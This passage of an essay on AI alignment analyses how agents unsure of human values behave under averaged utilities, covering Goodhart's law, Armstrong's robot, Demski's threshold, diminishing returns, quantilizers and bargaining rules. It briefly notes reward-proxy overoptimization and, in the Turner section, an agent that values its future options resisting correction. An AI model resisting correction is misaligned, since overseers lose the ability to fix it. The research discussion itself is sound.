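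The ideal expectation under φ is the right thing to maximize, and the expectation under φ̃ is an easier substitute for it, which makes it a proxy. The agent will tend to pick options that φ̃ overrates, an effect the team call a second-level Goodhart's law. They still hope that Bayesian reasoning helps, because the estimated expectation should be closer to the ideal one than the raw proxy was to the true utility.

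The loss depends on which options the agent misestimates. If the estimated expectation is within ε of the ideal one for every option, the chosen option falls short of the ideal choice by at most 2ε. The worst case is when the agent undervalues the ideal choice by ε and overvalues its own by ε. Some formal results similarly relate the effect of a wrong prior to the size of its error. *Priors Matter* (2025) cites work on bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly picks among options with unknown payoffs, where the loss from a wrong prior depends on how far it is from the true one. *Optimal Policy Choices Under Uncertainty* (2025) estimates a prior from data on many policies and bounds the average squared gap between the resulting posterior means and those computed from the true prior.

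But an error that is small on average can be large for the option the agent picks. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a model is accurate, stable and calibrated on historical data from randomized treatment, yet the treatment it predicts is best achieves nothing. The gap between the predicted and actual effect can be arbitrarily large, because optimizing moves the decision into a region with few data. The example is artificial, but ordinary linear regression with many variables can err in a similar way.

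The AI Safety Camp team simulated the second-level problem with safe options, whose proxy scores track true utility, and unsafe options, whose scores barely do. Most options with the highest proxy scores are unsafe, so average true utility falls at the top of the ranking. An agent that knew φ could avoid the unsafe options, but one whose estimate of φ was unreliable for them still chose them. The simulation assumes that the estimate is worst where the proxy is worst, so it illustrates the problem but does not show how common it is.

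The team considered having the agent put a probability distribution over its possible errors in φ̃, but expected this to lead only to a third-level Goodhart's law. Averaging turns a distribution over distributions over utility functions into one distribution over utility functions, so the agent just replaces its old estimate with another. If the new estimate is better, the team argue, the agent did a poor job of forming φ̃ in the first place. A commenter on the report was more optimistic. He noted that other applications of Bayesian methods often work even though their priors are never exactly right, and suggested choosing conservative priors and proving bounds on how much Goodhart failure they allow.

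*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, March 2026) studies an agent that knows exactly how its environment works and maximizes a fixed proxy that scores outcomes. It proves that, under the paper's conditions, the agent does catastrophically worse than an uninformed policy if the proxy contains too little information about the true reward. An example of an uninformed policy is an untrained network controlling a robot, which will probably fall over and do no harm. An agent whose capabilities are limited by the right amount does better than either.

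This does not contradict the guarantee. The uninformed policy is available to the agent, so with a correct joint prior over values and environments, maximizing the posterior mean would do at least as well on average. The conditions of Marklund and colleagues can hold only if the way the world works is evidence about what people value. Otherwise an agent that maximized the average reward function would always match the uninformed policy. Their proxy doesn't reflect that evidence, because its scores stay the same whatever the agent learns about its environment. A mixture utility fixed before deployment has the same defect. For instance, if harmless fumbling tends to leave the world in a state people like, that is evidence about their values, and a fixed function of outcomes can't reflect it.

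If the belief is only an estimate, the agent could also optimize less. A quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed, ranks options by estimated utility and samples from the top fraction q of a base distribution, such as typical human behaviour. No outcome becomes more than 1/q times as likely as under the base distribution, so with q at 1%, a disaster that typical behaviour causes once in a million cases happens at most once in ten thousand. *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* proposes setting the amount of optimization from a measured bound on how reliable the agent's distribution over utility functions is, so that the agent optimizes harder as it learns more. Demski finds this property appealing, and it informs his view that representing uncertainty justifies only limited optimization pressure. The proposal has three acknowledged drawbacks. The bound gives little assurance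 in situations that never occur in the training data, the limit on optimization makes the agent less capable and so tempts people to remove it, and a quantilizer may build a successor that maximizes. The AI Safety Camp team had begun testing such methods against plain maximization but had no results to report.

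## Why linear utilities lead to all-or-nothing choices

The gardener that is 60% sure of vegetables and 40% sure of flowers plants vegetables in all 100 beds. Switching one bed from flowers to vegetables gains 0.6 points of mixture utility and loses 0.4, and this net gain of 0.2 is the same for the hundredth bed as for the first. No mixed garden can be best, because switching one more bed would always improve it.

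The general case works the same way. Suppose an agent has a budget B and spends an amount xᵢ on serving hypothesis i, which has probability pᵢ. Each unit of spending brings rᵢ points under that hypothesis and none under the others. The agent maximizes

Σᵢ pᵢ · rᵢ · xᵢ, where the xᵢ add up to B and none is negative.

Each unit of the budget adds at most the largest product pᵢ · rᵢ to expected utility, so the agent does best by spending everything on the hypothesis with that product. If several hypotheses tie exactly for the largest product, the agent can divide the budget among them without loss. The chosen hypothesis need not be the most probable, because a large enough rᵢ makes up for a small pᵢ. The choice therefore also depends on how the hypotheses' utilities are scaled relative to one another.

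### Armstrong's robot

In *When Goodharting is optimal*, Armstrong describes a robot on a row of three squares. Each turn, it can move one square or stay put. One possible reward function gives it a point for every turn on the left square, and the other gives it a point for every turn on the right square. The robot is 50.1% sure that the first is correct and 49.9% sure that the second is, and it cannot learn more. Its best plan is to go to the left square and stay there forever.

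Suppose it starts in the centre and has 1,000 turns.

| Plan | Turns on the left | Turns on the right | Mixture utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go left and stay | 1,000 | 0 | 501 |
| Go right and stay | 0 | 1,000 | 499 |
| Stay left for 500 turns, then cross | 500 | 499 | 499.5 |
| Go back and forth without stopping | 250 | 250 | 250 |

If the probability of "left" fell from 50.1% to 49.9%, the robot would spend all 1,000 turns on the right. The two plans differ in mixture utility by only 2 points out of about 500, but the owners really want one side or the other, so one plan gives them every point and the other gives them none. A small error in the robot's probabilities can therefore make it choose the plan that gives them none.

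### Is the gamble a failure?

Armstrong says that this looks like a Goodhart failure but is not one. His argument concerns mutually exclusive reward functions, meaning that whenever one gives points the other gives none. Suppose a woman who cares only about turns on the right has to choose the robot's rule before anyone knows the probabilities, and she thinks her reward function is equally likely to be the more or the less probable of the two. If the robot follows the more probable function, she expects 500 turns, half of 1,000. If it goes back and forth, she gets 250. She therefore chooses the first rule, and a man who cares only about turns on the left would choose it for the same reason. She would object only after learning that the probabilities went against her.

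The argument is sound, but the gamble's advantage is small. It looks large mostly because the gamble is compared with a robot that wastes half its turns in the centre. A robot that crosses only once gives her 499 or 500 turns, depending on which side it visits first, so the gamble beats it by half a turn on average. If crossing took no time, crossing once would be as good for her as the gamble.

The argument also gives no reason to follow the more probable function. Armstrong notes that always following the less probable one, or picking one at random, is just as good beforehand, because nobody yet knows which is which. Following the probabilities makes sense because they may be accurate. If the robot is 90% sure and its probabilities are correct, following the more probable function brings 900 turns on average, compared with about 500 for an even split. At 50.1%, there is almost no benefit.

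The woman's calculation also assumes that her function has an even chance of being the more probable one. Armstrong doubts that this holds for human values, because learning processes tend to favour simple functions and what people want is complicated. If her function is the more probable one only 30% of the time, the gamble gives her 300 turns on average, while an even split gives her about 500. Armstrong would then raise the probability of the right function or, as a second-best option, force the system to treat the candidates more evenly.

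Even when the gamble is the best choice beforehand, it does not follow that people should accept the result. A designer who is unsure of her own values bears both the possible gain and the possible loss, so she has some reason to stand by her choice. But the robot's owners may have known all along that they wanted "right", and nobody asked them to accept a gamble. If they could complain, their complaint would be evidence of what they want, and a robot able to learn would switch to "right". Armstrong's example assumes this can't happen. The gamble also treats the second 500 turns as worth as much as the first 500, which is false for anything with diminishing returns.

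Neth gives two conditions under which an extreme outcome is a real loss. Both concern features that a proxy leaves out, and a robot that stays on the left acts exactly as if its goal left out the right square. Minimal Balance holds when every feasible outcome that is best by the true utility keeps at least one omitted feature above its minimum. Maximizing the proxy then always misses the best outcome. Actual Balance is stricter, requiring that some omitted feature is above its minimum today and that every feasible outcome with that feature at its minimum is worse than today. Maximizing the proxy then eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing.

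If the owners want only turns on the right, the robot's choice fails the first test, and it also fails the second if the robot currently spends some of its time on the right. Neth supports the first condition by imagining the features as parties bargaining over fixed resources, where a reasonable agreement would leave something for those the proxy ignores. Armstrong's imagined parties choose to gamble instead, but the cases differ. Neth's features all contribute to the true utility at the same time, as happiness and beauty might, whereas only one of Armstrong's two reward functions is correct. Going left forever sacrifices something people care about if they value both squares. If they value only one and the robot can't tell which, an even split guarantees that about half the turns are wasted.

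### When the options allow a compromise

The all-or-nothing result requires linear utilities, but it also depends on which combinations of scores the agent can reach. Armstrong describes these with the Pareto boundary, the set of policies that cannot be improved under one reward function without becoming worse under another. If this boundary is a straight line, as it is for the gardener, the best point jumps from one end to the other as the probabilities change. If it bulges outward, the best point moves gradually along it, and a small error in the probabilities does little harm.

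In Neth's model of happiness x and beauty y, the resource limit 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20 means that each further unit of either good uses more resources than the one before. Suppose an agent gives probability p to the hypothesis that only happiness counts and 1 − p to the hypothesis that only beauty counts, with utility linear under both. At the best point, a little more of the resource must add the same expected utility whichever good it goes to, so p / 2^x = (1 − p) / 2^y. This gives 2^x = 20p and 2^y = 20(1 − p). At p = 0.5, x and y are both about 3.32. At p = 0.501, x rises by about 0.003. At p = 0.6, the agent chooses about 3.58 of happiness and 3 of beauty. It gives up beauty altogether only when p reaches 0.95.

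Armstrong makes a similar point by adding squares to the robot's world. One new square gives 0.7 points a turn under the left function and 0.5 under the right, and another gives the reverse. If the robot assigns the left function a probability of 50.1%, the first new square is worth 0.501 × 0.7 + 0.499 × 0.5 ≈ 0.60 a turn, more than the 0.501 on the left square, so the robot goes there and stays. The owners get at least half a point a turn whichever function is correct. The robot would return to the left square only if its probability for the left function rose above 62.5%.

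With other squares, the robot can harm people. Suppose one square gives 1.5 points under the left function and −0.1 under the right, and another gives the reverse. The robot picks the first, which is worth about 0.70 a turn in expectation, and harms people who want "right". They would still have accepted the gamble beforehand, because an even chance of 1.5 or −0.1 averages 0.7.

It is unclear which case is more typical of human values. A summary of Armstrong's post in the Alignment Newsletter raised the concern that limited resources would make reward functions compete. Armstrong replied that people routinely gain from trade when resources are limited, and that the real problem is goals that directly oppose each other. His example is the goal of making people happy, opposed by a view on which only reducing suffering matters.

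### Sequential decisions

Linear objectives favour extremes even when a system takes a long series of actions, and *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* gives a geometric reason. A policy's occupancy measure lists the visit counts from Ramachandran and Amir's proof for each action in each state. Expected return is the sum of each count times its reward, so it is linear in the occupancy measure.

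The occupancy measures of all policies form a polytope, a solid with flat sides and finitely many corners (vertices). Every vertex belongs to a deterministic policy, one that never randomizes. The proof starts with a policy that randomizes and picks a deterministic policy that takes only actions the first one sometimes takes. It subtracts the largest multiple of the second policy's occupancy measure that leaves no entry negative. After rescaling, the remainder belongs to a valid policy that makes fewer random choices. Repeating this step shows that the original occupancy measure is a weighted average of the occupancy measures of deterministic policies.

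A linear function's value at a weighted average of points is the weighted average of its values at those points, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. Some deterministic policy at a vertex is therefore always optimal. If the robot tossed a fair coin in the centre and then stayed on whichever side it reached, it would average 500 turns on each side and get a mixture utility of 500, halfway between the 499 and 501 of the two vertices.

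Randomizing between policies brings no gain, by the vertex result, but a deterministic policy can still serve both hypotheses, as going to the square worth 0.7 and 0.5 points does. All-or-nothing choices follow when the only vertices worth choosing are those that serve a single hypothesis.

The same geometry allows a small change in the objective to produce a large change in behaviour. Karwowski and colleagues illustrate this with two states and two actions, where the polytope is a polygon and each reward function is a direction across it. When the angle between the proxy and the true reward passes a critical value, the proxy's best policy jumps to a different corner. Training on a proxy past that angle first raises the true reward, until the policy reaches an edge of the polygon. The policy then moves along the edge towards the corner that maximises the proxy, and the true reward falls.

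Their larger experiment bears on averaging because its proxies were mixtures. Each run drew a true reward function and a second one at random and blended them in various proportions, as an agent would if it gave some probability to the true function and the rest to a rival. In 19.3% of 30,400 data points, from grids, trees and randomly generated environments, the true reward rose and then fell as optimization pressure increased. The drop was less common when the proxy was closer to the true reward. Giving the true function some weight therefore did not always prevent the harmful form of Goodhart's law. Because the rewards were random, the rate is little evidence of how often this would happen with human values.

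In *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026) treat the collapse onto one behaviour as a fault in the objective, and argue that a system unsure of the reward should behave in varied ways. Their method draws several actions from the policy and one reward function from the agent's distribution over reward functions, then scores only the best action under that function. If each candidate function has a different single correct answer and all the functions are equally probable, the only optimal policy gives each answer the same probability.

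With two draws, the robot's best policy under this objective would be to choose left with probability 0.501 and right with probability 0.499, so the sudden flip disappears. The objective suits a language model that offers a user several answers to pick from. It helps less with a robot that acts once, because the robot still ends up entirely on one side.

Armstrong's robot also never finds out which function is correct. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, study an assistant that cannot investigate but expects a person to reveal the true reward function eventually. They prove that its best plan trades off the average reward it collects while waiting against its ability to pursue many possible goals afterwards. As the expected wait grows without limit, that ability stops mattering and the best plan is to maximize the average reward.

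Suppose the left and right squares lock once the robot enters, and the owners will announce the true function after 100 turns. The robot expects 501 points if it goes left at once, but is certain of 900 if it waits in the centre. Waiting is better as long as the announcement comes before turn 499. Turner and colleagues warn that an agent that values its own future options may also try to stop people from correcting it.

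### Demski's one-half threshold

The robot has only two hypotheses. In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Demski allows any number of them and asks how much weight the true utility needs to be sure of some consideration. His first-pass answer is more than one half.

Scale every hypothesis so that its worst available outcome scores 0 and its best scores 1. Let T be the true utility, w its weight, and O the weighted average of all its rivals. The mixture utility is

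M = w · T + (1 − w) · O.

The outcome that is best for the true utility T scores at least w, the weight on T, even if its utility is 0 under every rival. An outcome with T = 0 scores at most 1 − w, which it reaches only if its utility is 1 under every rival. If w is above one half, the agent will never choose an outcome with T = 0, because the best outcome for T scores higher. If w is below one half, the agent can choose an outcome with T = 0 if its utility is 1 under every rival.

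The same inequality gives a minimum true utility for larger weights. The chosen outcome must score at least w, and the rival hypotheses can contribute at most 1 − w, so its true utility is at least (2w − 1) / w. This minimum is one third for a weight of 0.6, two thirds for 0.75 and about 0.89 for 0.9.

When the true utility has a weight below one half, the agent's choice depends on whether the rivals can be satisfied together. If the true utility has a weight of 20%, eight rivals have 10% each, and every outcome can satisfy only one of the nine, the agent satisfies the true utility. But suppose there are ten hypotheses with equal weights. An outcome that scores 0.5 under nine of them and 0 under the tenth has a mixture utility of 0.45, so it beats one that scores 0.4 under all ten. Demski worries about cases like this, where a moderate gain under many hypotheses outweighs a total loss under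 one. He adds that dismissing them as improbable requires an assumption about what highly optimized outcomes look like.

Demski points out that weights set the rate at which the agent trades one hypothesis against another, not the share of resources each receives. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, the agent gives up a point of the first whenever it can gain more than two thirds of a point of the second, with no limit on how often it does so. In the comments, he imagines an AI system that gives equal probability to wanting paperclips and wanting staples. It has no reason to make half of each. It might look for an object that works as both, but if such a hybrid needs much more material, it will gamble on one product. With equal probabilities, the gamble is better only if the hybrid needs more than twice as much material. If the system were 90% sure of paperclips, about 11% more would be enough.

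Demski thinks that the worst case overstates the danger, because plausible hypotheses should overlap. Hypotheses gain weight by matching people's intuitions or predicting their behaviour, so they should agree with the true utility about many outcomes. He suggests defining overlap formally and working out what it guarantees. In one simple version, the rivals' average score never differs from the true utility by more than d. The mixture is then wrong by at most (1 − w)d, and the agent loses at most twice that. With a weight of only 10% on the true utility and d = 0.2, the chosen outcome still has a true utility of at least 0.64. But the bound requires agreement on every outcome, including the strange ones that a powerful optimizer might find, and Demski expects the hypotheses to disagree most about those. He later said that their shared origin in the same data was not quite helpful enough.

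Armstrong replied that the threshold is correct only if the true utility is roughly linear in resources. If it falls steeply when some key variable is lost, he argued, the agent will probably lose only a limited amount of true utility. The inequality holds for any functions on a scale from 0 to 1, whether or not they are linear in resources. Armstrong was objecting to the worst case, in which the best plan for the rivals leaves the true utility at zero and no slightly less extreme plan does better. When a small share of the resources secures most of the true utility, a slightly less extreme plan usually does better. Demski agreed that further assumptions were needed but was not sure that they should be about resources.

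## How diminishing returns lead to compromise

The gardener who is 60% sure the owners want vegetables plants them in every bed only because the hundredth bed counts for as much as the first. Few owners feel that way, since a family with 99 beds of vegetables has little use for one more. If the vegetable hypothesis reflects this, the gardener will at some point do better by planting some flowers, in case the owners wanted those.

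How many flowers depends on how fast the returns diminish. Economists often use a family of functions in which one number, the curvature r, sets the speed. If x is the amount spent on serving a hypothesis, its utility is

U(x) = x^(1 − r) / (1 − r), or ln x when r = 1.

A small extra unit is then worth x^(−r). When r is 0, every unit is worth the same, which is the linear case. When r is 1, doubling the amount halves the value of the next unit, and when r is 2, it cuts that value to a quarter.

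Suppose the agent gives probability p to one hypothesis and 1 − p to its rival, and spends x and y on them from a fixed budget. If the last unit spent on one of them added more expected utility than the last unit spent on the other, the agent could gain by moving money across. At the best split the two are therefore equal:

p · x^(−r) = (1 − p) · y^(−r), which gives x / y = (p / (1 − p))^(1/r).

The ratio of the shares equals the ratio of the probabilities raised to the power 1/r. The gardener's odds are 1.5 to 1 in favor of vegetables, so with r = 1 it plants 60 beds of vegetables and 40 of flowers. With r = 0.5 it plants about 69 and 31, and with r = 2 about 55 and 45. An agent that is 90% sure of one hypothesis divides its budget as follows.

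| Curvature r | Ratio of shares | Share of the unlikely hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6,561 to 1 | 0.015% |
| 0.5 | 81 to 1 | 1.2% |
| 1 | 9 to 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 3 to 1 | 25% |
| 10 | 1.25 to 1 | 45% |

A small share of the budget can yield a disproportionate share of the utility, because the first units add the most. With r = 0.5, the unlikely hypothesis gets 1.2% of the budget but 11% of the utility it would get from the whole budget. The likely hypothesis still gets 99.4% of its maximum utility.

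When the probabilities are close, very little curvature is needed to produce a compromise. For Armstrong's robot, which is 50.1% sure of the left square, r = 0.01 would bring the split to about 60 to 40. With more than two hypotheses, each gets a share proportional to its probability raised to the power 1/r. Among 1,000 equally probable hypotheses, each gets 0.1% of the budget. If one of them is the true utility and r is 0.5, people end up with about 3% of what they could have had. This is a compromise because no hypothesis is left at its minimum, but it isn't a good outcome.

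Curvature also matters when one hypothesis is harder to satisfy than another. Armstrong worries that an averaging agent will put its effort into the hypotheses that are easy to satisfy, while what people ideally want may be difficult to achieve. Suppose two hypotheses are equally probable, but one needs ten times as much money for the same result. With r = 0.5, the difficult hypothesis gets a tenth as much money as the easy one. With r = 1 they get the same amount, and with r = 2 the difficult one gets about three times as much, because underfunding it would lose so much utility.

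### Curvature near zero

Diminishing returns alone do not guarantee a compromise. Suppose both hypotheses have the utility ln(1 + x), which has diminishing returns at every level of spending, and their probabilities are again 0.9 and 0.1. With a budget of 1, the agent spends everything on the likely hypothesis. The last bit spent there still adds expected utility at a rate of 0.9 / 2 = 0.45 per unit, while the first bit spent on the unlikely hypothesis would add only 0.1 per unit. The agent starts spending on the unlikely hypothesis once the budget passes 8. With a budget of 1,000, the best split satisfies (1 + x) / (1 + y) = 9, where x and y are the amounts spent on the likely and unlikely hypotheses, so the unlikely hypothesis gets about 99 units.

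The power functions never behave like this, because the value of the next unit grows without limit as the amount falls towards zero. Economists count this among the Inada conditions, a set of assumptions about the shape of utility functions. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with bread, which is enormously valuable to someone who has none. With ln(1 + x), the first unit is worth no more than 1, so a sufficiently improbable hypothesis gets nothing.

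The 1 in ln(1 + x) can naturally be read as the amount of the good that the world already has. Returns usually diminish with the total amount, and the agent adds only part of that total. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, make this point about a donor whose fortune is small beside global spending on each cause. Doubling her gift roughly doubles its effect, even if the value of total spending on the cause levels off. By the same reasoning, a minor agent may reasonably put everything into one hypothesis, while an agent that controls most of the resources should spread them. The curvature therefore matters most for powerful agents, which are the ones that worry AI safety researchers.

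Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested a curved combination of scores on language models. They trained a small model, Gemma 2B, on the sum of a helpfulness score and a harmlessness score, and compared this with training on the same sum after transforming the harmlessness score. Above a threshold of zero, the transformed score was ln(1 + x), where x is the original score. Below it, the transformed score fell twice as steeply as the original. A larger model then judged the answers. Excluding ties, the version trained with the transformed score won 75% of comparisons on harmlessness and 52% on helpfulness.

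That is weak evidence for diminishing returns as such. When Maura-Rivero and colleagues dropped the logarithm and kept the steeper penalty, the results hardly changed, but helpfulness fell severely when they dropped the penalty. People also want both of the things the two scores measure, whereas at most one value hypothesis is correct. The experiment supports heavily penalizing very low scores, which is one way to stop an optimizer from sacrificing something entirely.

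### Armstrong's robot with slowly diminishing returns

Armstrong makes the robot's returns diminish much more slowly. A turn on the left square is worth 1 / (log n + 1) under the left function, where n is the number of turns the robot has already spent there, and the right square works the same way under the right function. After a million turns on one square, the next is still worth about 7% of the first. He also discounts later turns, because a robot with unlimited time could otherwise put off crossing forever. He concludes that for any discount rate, and any probabilities above zero for the two functions, the best plan visits both squares infinitely often.

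Suppose the robot is 50.1% sure of "left", has 1,000 turns and loses no time in crossing. It would spend about 507 turns on the left and 493 on the right. If its probability for "left" fell to 49.9%, it would spend about 493 on the left and 507 on the right, whereas the linear robot would switch all 1,000 turns from left to right.

The guarantee of "infinitely often" is much weaker for an unlikely hypothesis. A robot that is 90% sure of "left" has no reason to cross until it has spent about 3,000 turns there, when the value of another turn on the left falls to 0.9 / 9 = 0.1, the value of a first turn on the right. A robot that is 99% sure has no reason to cross for more than 10^42 turns. With any realistic discount, that robot's behaviour is in practice all-or-nothing, even though its returns diminish and its best plan eventually crosses.

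The amount of curvature in human values therefore matters, but nobody has measured it at the relevant scale. Armstrong's evidence is an intuition that many people share. He argues that a universe with twice as much friendship and no fun is not as good as one with the usual amounts of both, and that a universe with no people is a failure, not just the zero point on a scale. He also expects that two small changes that cancel out today would do serious damage if each were a million times larger. In the comments on *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, he proposed that the best utility function behaves like a softened minimum of the things people care about, which corresponds to strong curvature (a high r). His earlier model in *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* used square roots, which correspond to r = 0.5, before he replaced the average with a minimum.

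### The shape of the options

Linear utilities can also produce a compromise if the options have diminishing returns. Suppose an agent can reach any combination of happiness x and beauty y within the quarter circle x² + y² ≤ 100. It assigns probability 0.9 to a hypothesis that values only happiness and 0.1 to one that values only beauty, both linearly. Expected utility is highest where x / y = 9, at about x = 9.94 and y = 1.10. Near the happiness end of the arc, the agent can gain a noticeable amount of beauty for a tiny loss of happiness, so it never gives up beauty entirely, however improbable the beauty hypothesis is. In Neth's model, the happiness lost per unit of beauty does not quite fall to zero at the end of the boundary, which is why beauty disappeared at 95%.

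The quarter circle is equivalent to the case r = 0.5. If x² is the money spent on happiness, the spending is 98.8 and 1.2, the same 81 to 1 ratio as in the table. The agent makes the same choice whether money turns into happiness at a diminishing rate or people value happiness at a diminishing rate.

Economies of scale can also cancel diminishing returns in value. If the amount of a good rises with the square of spending, because large projects are more efficient, and its value rises with the square root of the amount, then value rises in proportion to spending and the agent goes back to all-or-nothing choices. So the designer of an agent with curved utilities still needs to know whether the agent's projects have economies of scale.

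Splitting the resources can even be the worst choice. In an example from Kaczmarek and colleagues, a flood is approaching two mineshafts, with 10 giraffes trapped in one and 20 canaries in the other. Using all the bricks to block one shaft saves the animals in it and drowns the others. Dividing the bricks between the shafts kills all 30, and doing nothing saves 6 giraffes and 12 canaries. Suppose the rescuer gives 50% credence to counting all the animals equally and 50% to counting a canary as a quarter of a giraffe. The four options then score as follows.

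| Option | All animals equal | A canary counts a quarter | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the giraffes' shaft | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Block the canaries' shaft | 20 | 5 | 12.5 |
| Block neither | 18 | 9 | 13.5 |
| Divide the bricks | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both views rank dividing the bricks last. A good compromise divides the value between the hypotheses, and that may require leaving the bricks alone.

### Shared goods and opposed values

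Armstrong's robot settled on the square worth 0.7 points under one function and 0.5 under the other. This kind of compromise doesn't require diminishing returns, only an option that scores well enough under several hypotheses. The more hypotheses there are, the lower its score under each can be. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) describes people who value simulations of themselves a thousand times as much as a shared good, and simulations of other people hardly at all. All their values are linear. If a million of them agree to spend everything on the shared good, each gets a million times as much of it as they could have bought alone, which they value a thousand times as much as the simulations they could have bought of themselves.

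An agent that averages over value hypotheses reaches the same result without negotiating. If it has a million equally probable hypotheses, one for each of these people, a unit spent on one person's simulations adds 1,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.001 to the mixture utility, while a unit spent on the shared good adds 1. The agent prefers the shared good whenever there are more than 1,000 hypotheses.

If Demski's paperclip and staple system has linear utilities and is 90% sure of paperclips, it builds a hybrid only when the hybrid needs at most about 11% more material than a paperclip. Diminishing returns greatly relax this condition. With any of the power functions, the last unit of material is worth the same in paperclips as in staples at the best split. If a hybrid needs k times the material, a unit of material spent on hybrids yields 1/k as many of each, so it is worth 2/k times as much as a unit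 spent on either alone. The system will therefore build some hybrids whenever they need less than twice the material, whatever its probabilities. It would make mostly paperclips and get its few staples from the hybrids.

Compromise is harder when values are opposed. Armstrong's antagonistic squares gave 1.5 points under one function and −0.1 under the other. He first described the problem as a negative sum, but a commenter pointed out that these squares have a higher total, 1.4, than the harmless squares, which gave 0.7 and 0.5. The problem is that the best square for one function hurts the other. Armstrong agreed and reworded the post. He also replied that diminishing returns reduce the problem when pursuing one goal only makes another harder to reach, but can't solve it when advancing one goal sets the other back.

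His own squares are a mild case. If the robot divides its time equally between them and loses no time moving from one to the other, it earns 0.7 points a turn under each function, so diminishing returns would lead it to a split that leaves everyone better off. The benefit of splitting disappears as the harm approaches the size of the gain. If one hypothesis is the exact opposite of another, U and −U with probabilities p and 1 − p, the mixture utility is (2p − 1) · U. An agent that thinks U slightly more probable therefore puts all its effort into maximizing U, whatever U's curvature.

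Kaczmarek and colleagues describe a donor, Jane, who is torn between a theory on which more births make the world better and one on which they make it worse. Money for fertility scores 10 under the first theory and −10 under the second, money for contraception scores the reverse, and mosquito nets score 3 under both. If she splits her money between fertility and contraception, the effects cancel, so the nets are the only compromise. An averaging agent also chooses the nets if its probability for the pro-birth theory is between 0.35 and 0.65. At 0.7, fertility has an average score of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4, so the agent spends everything on it, which is harmful under the other theory.

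### Averaging rules that force a compromise

All of these compromises come from the hypotheses or from the options. Another way to get one is to change the averaging. Demski's weighted product, which gave the fruit buyer six apples and four pears, is an example. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, study this rule for people who are unsure which moral theory is right. They treat the theories as parties to a negotiation and borrow a formula that the mathematician John Nash proposed for bargaining. The agent chooses the option a that maximizes

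Π (EUᵢ(a) − dᵢ)^pᵢ,

the product, over all the theories, of each one's gain in expected utility raised to the power of its probability. Here dᵢ is what theory i would get if the negotiation failed. Taking logarithms turns this into Σ pᵢ · ln(EUᵢ(a) − dᵢ), which looks like the case r = 1. If dᵢ is each theory's worst available score and all the values are linear, the agent divides its budget in proportion to the probabilities.

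Maximizing the product and maximizing the average often lead to the same choice. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, one extreme option scores 1 under the first theory and 0 under the second, another scores the reverse, and a third option scores 0.7 under both. Both methods select the third option when the probability of the first theory is between 0.3 and 0.7. Outside that range, maximizing the average selects the extreme favoured by the more probable theory, while maximizing the product selects a lottery between that extreme and the third option. If the more probable theory has a probability of 0.9, the lottery gives the third option a one-third chance.

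But using the product is not the same as having values with diminishing returns, because the logarithm applies to each theory's expected utility, after the agent has averaged over chance events. Suppose James is evenly torn between giving 100 units to the poor and giving them to animals, and both theories are linear. The product is the same whether he splits the money or tosses a coin for all of it, since each theory's expected utility is 50 either way. If both theories had square-root returns and James averaged their expected utilities, the split would be worth √50 ≈ 7.1 and the coin toss 5. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split a donation would be equally happy to toss a coin. They suggest that either the values in such cases are not linear, or splitting is not really better.

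The product also depends on how one groups the decisions. In another of their examples, Jenny must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give a million dollars to homeless people or to work on reducing the risk of human extinction. She gives equal credence to a utilitarian theory, which slightly favours killing and strongly favours the extinction work, and to common-sense morality, which strongly opposes killing and slightly favours the homeless. If she takes the decisions one at a time, maximizing the product means tossing a coin for each. If she takes them together, it means letting the two die and funding the extinction work, which scores 9 out of a possible 10 under both theories. Maximizing the average leads to this pair either way. Letting the two die, for instance, loses 1 point under one theory and gains 19 under the other.

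Zeros and negative numbers also cause trouble. *Should we maximize the Geometric Expectation of Utility?* explains this for a closely related rule, which multiplies the utilities of uncertain outcomes. Any option with a chance of zero utility scores zero, however small the chance and however good the other outcomes, so all such options tie. If outcomes can be bad without limit, the product isn't defined. The result also depends on the starting level, because the rule responds to proportional changes. With value hypotheses, someone must therefore decide what counts as zero utility for each one.

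The case for the product is strongest when gains compound. In *Geometric Rationality*, Garrabrant (2022) groups Nash's formula with Kelly betting, which sizes bets to maximize long-run growth. A bet that multiplies a stake by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal chances raises it by 5% on average, but a gambler who keeps staking everything on it loses about 5% a round in the long run. This argument doesn't carry over easily to value uncertainty. The gambler gets a new draw each round, but the true utility, if there is one, stays the same, so later rounds can't make up for a wrong guess.

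Kaczmarek and colleagues nonetheless want a rule that splits resources. In their view, an agent with 60% confidence in one theory should by default let that theory direct 60% of its resources, and the theories may then trade if all of them gain. The weights would then set each hypothesis's share of the resources, which Demski pointed out they don't do in an average. Kaczmarek and colleagues show that splitting can score lower by the average's own standard. Suppose a donor is 60% sure that deworming does five times as much good per dollar as soup kitchens and 40% sure of the reverse. Giving everything to deworming has an expected score of 340, and a 60/40 split has 308. They accept the lower score because they doubt that one can compare the scores of different moral theories at all.

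Designers who can make such comparisons have less reason to force a compromise. If they believe that people's values have diminishing returns, they can write that into the hypotheses, as Armstrong's fourth condition requires, and the ordinary average will produce the compromise those values justify. The product is more useful when nobody knows the curvature. In the fruit example, if the household's values are linear, buying six apples and four pears loses 13% of expected utility. If they follow a square root, that purchase loses less than 1%, while buying only apples loses 17%. In a draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively favoured the average, provided the theories are on suitable scales, but in the published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, they regarded the question as open.

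### Compromises far from the present

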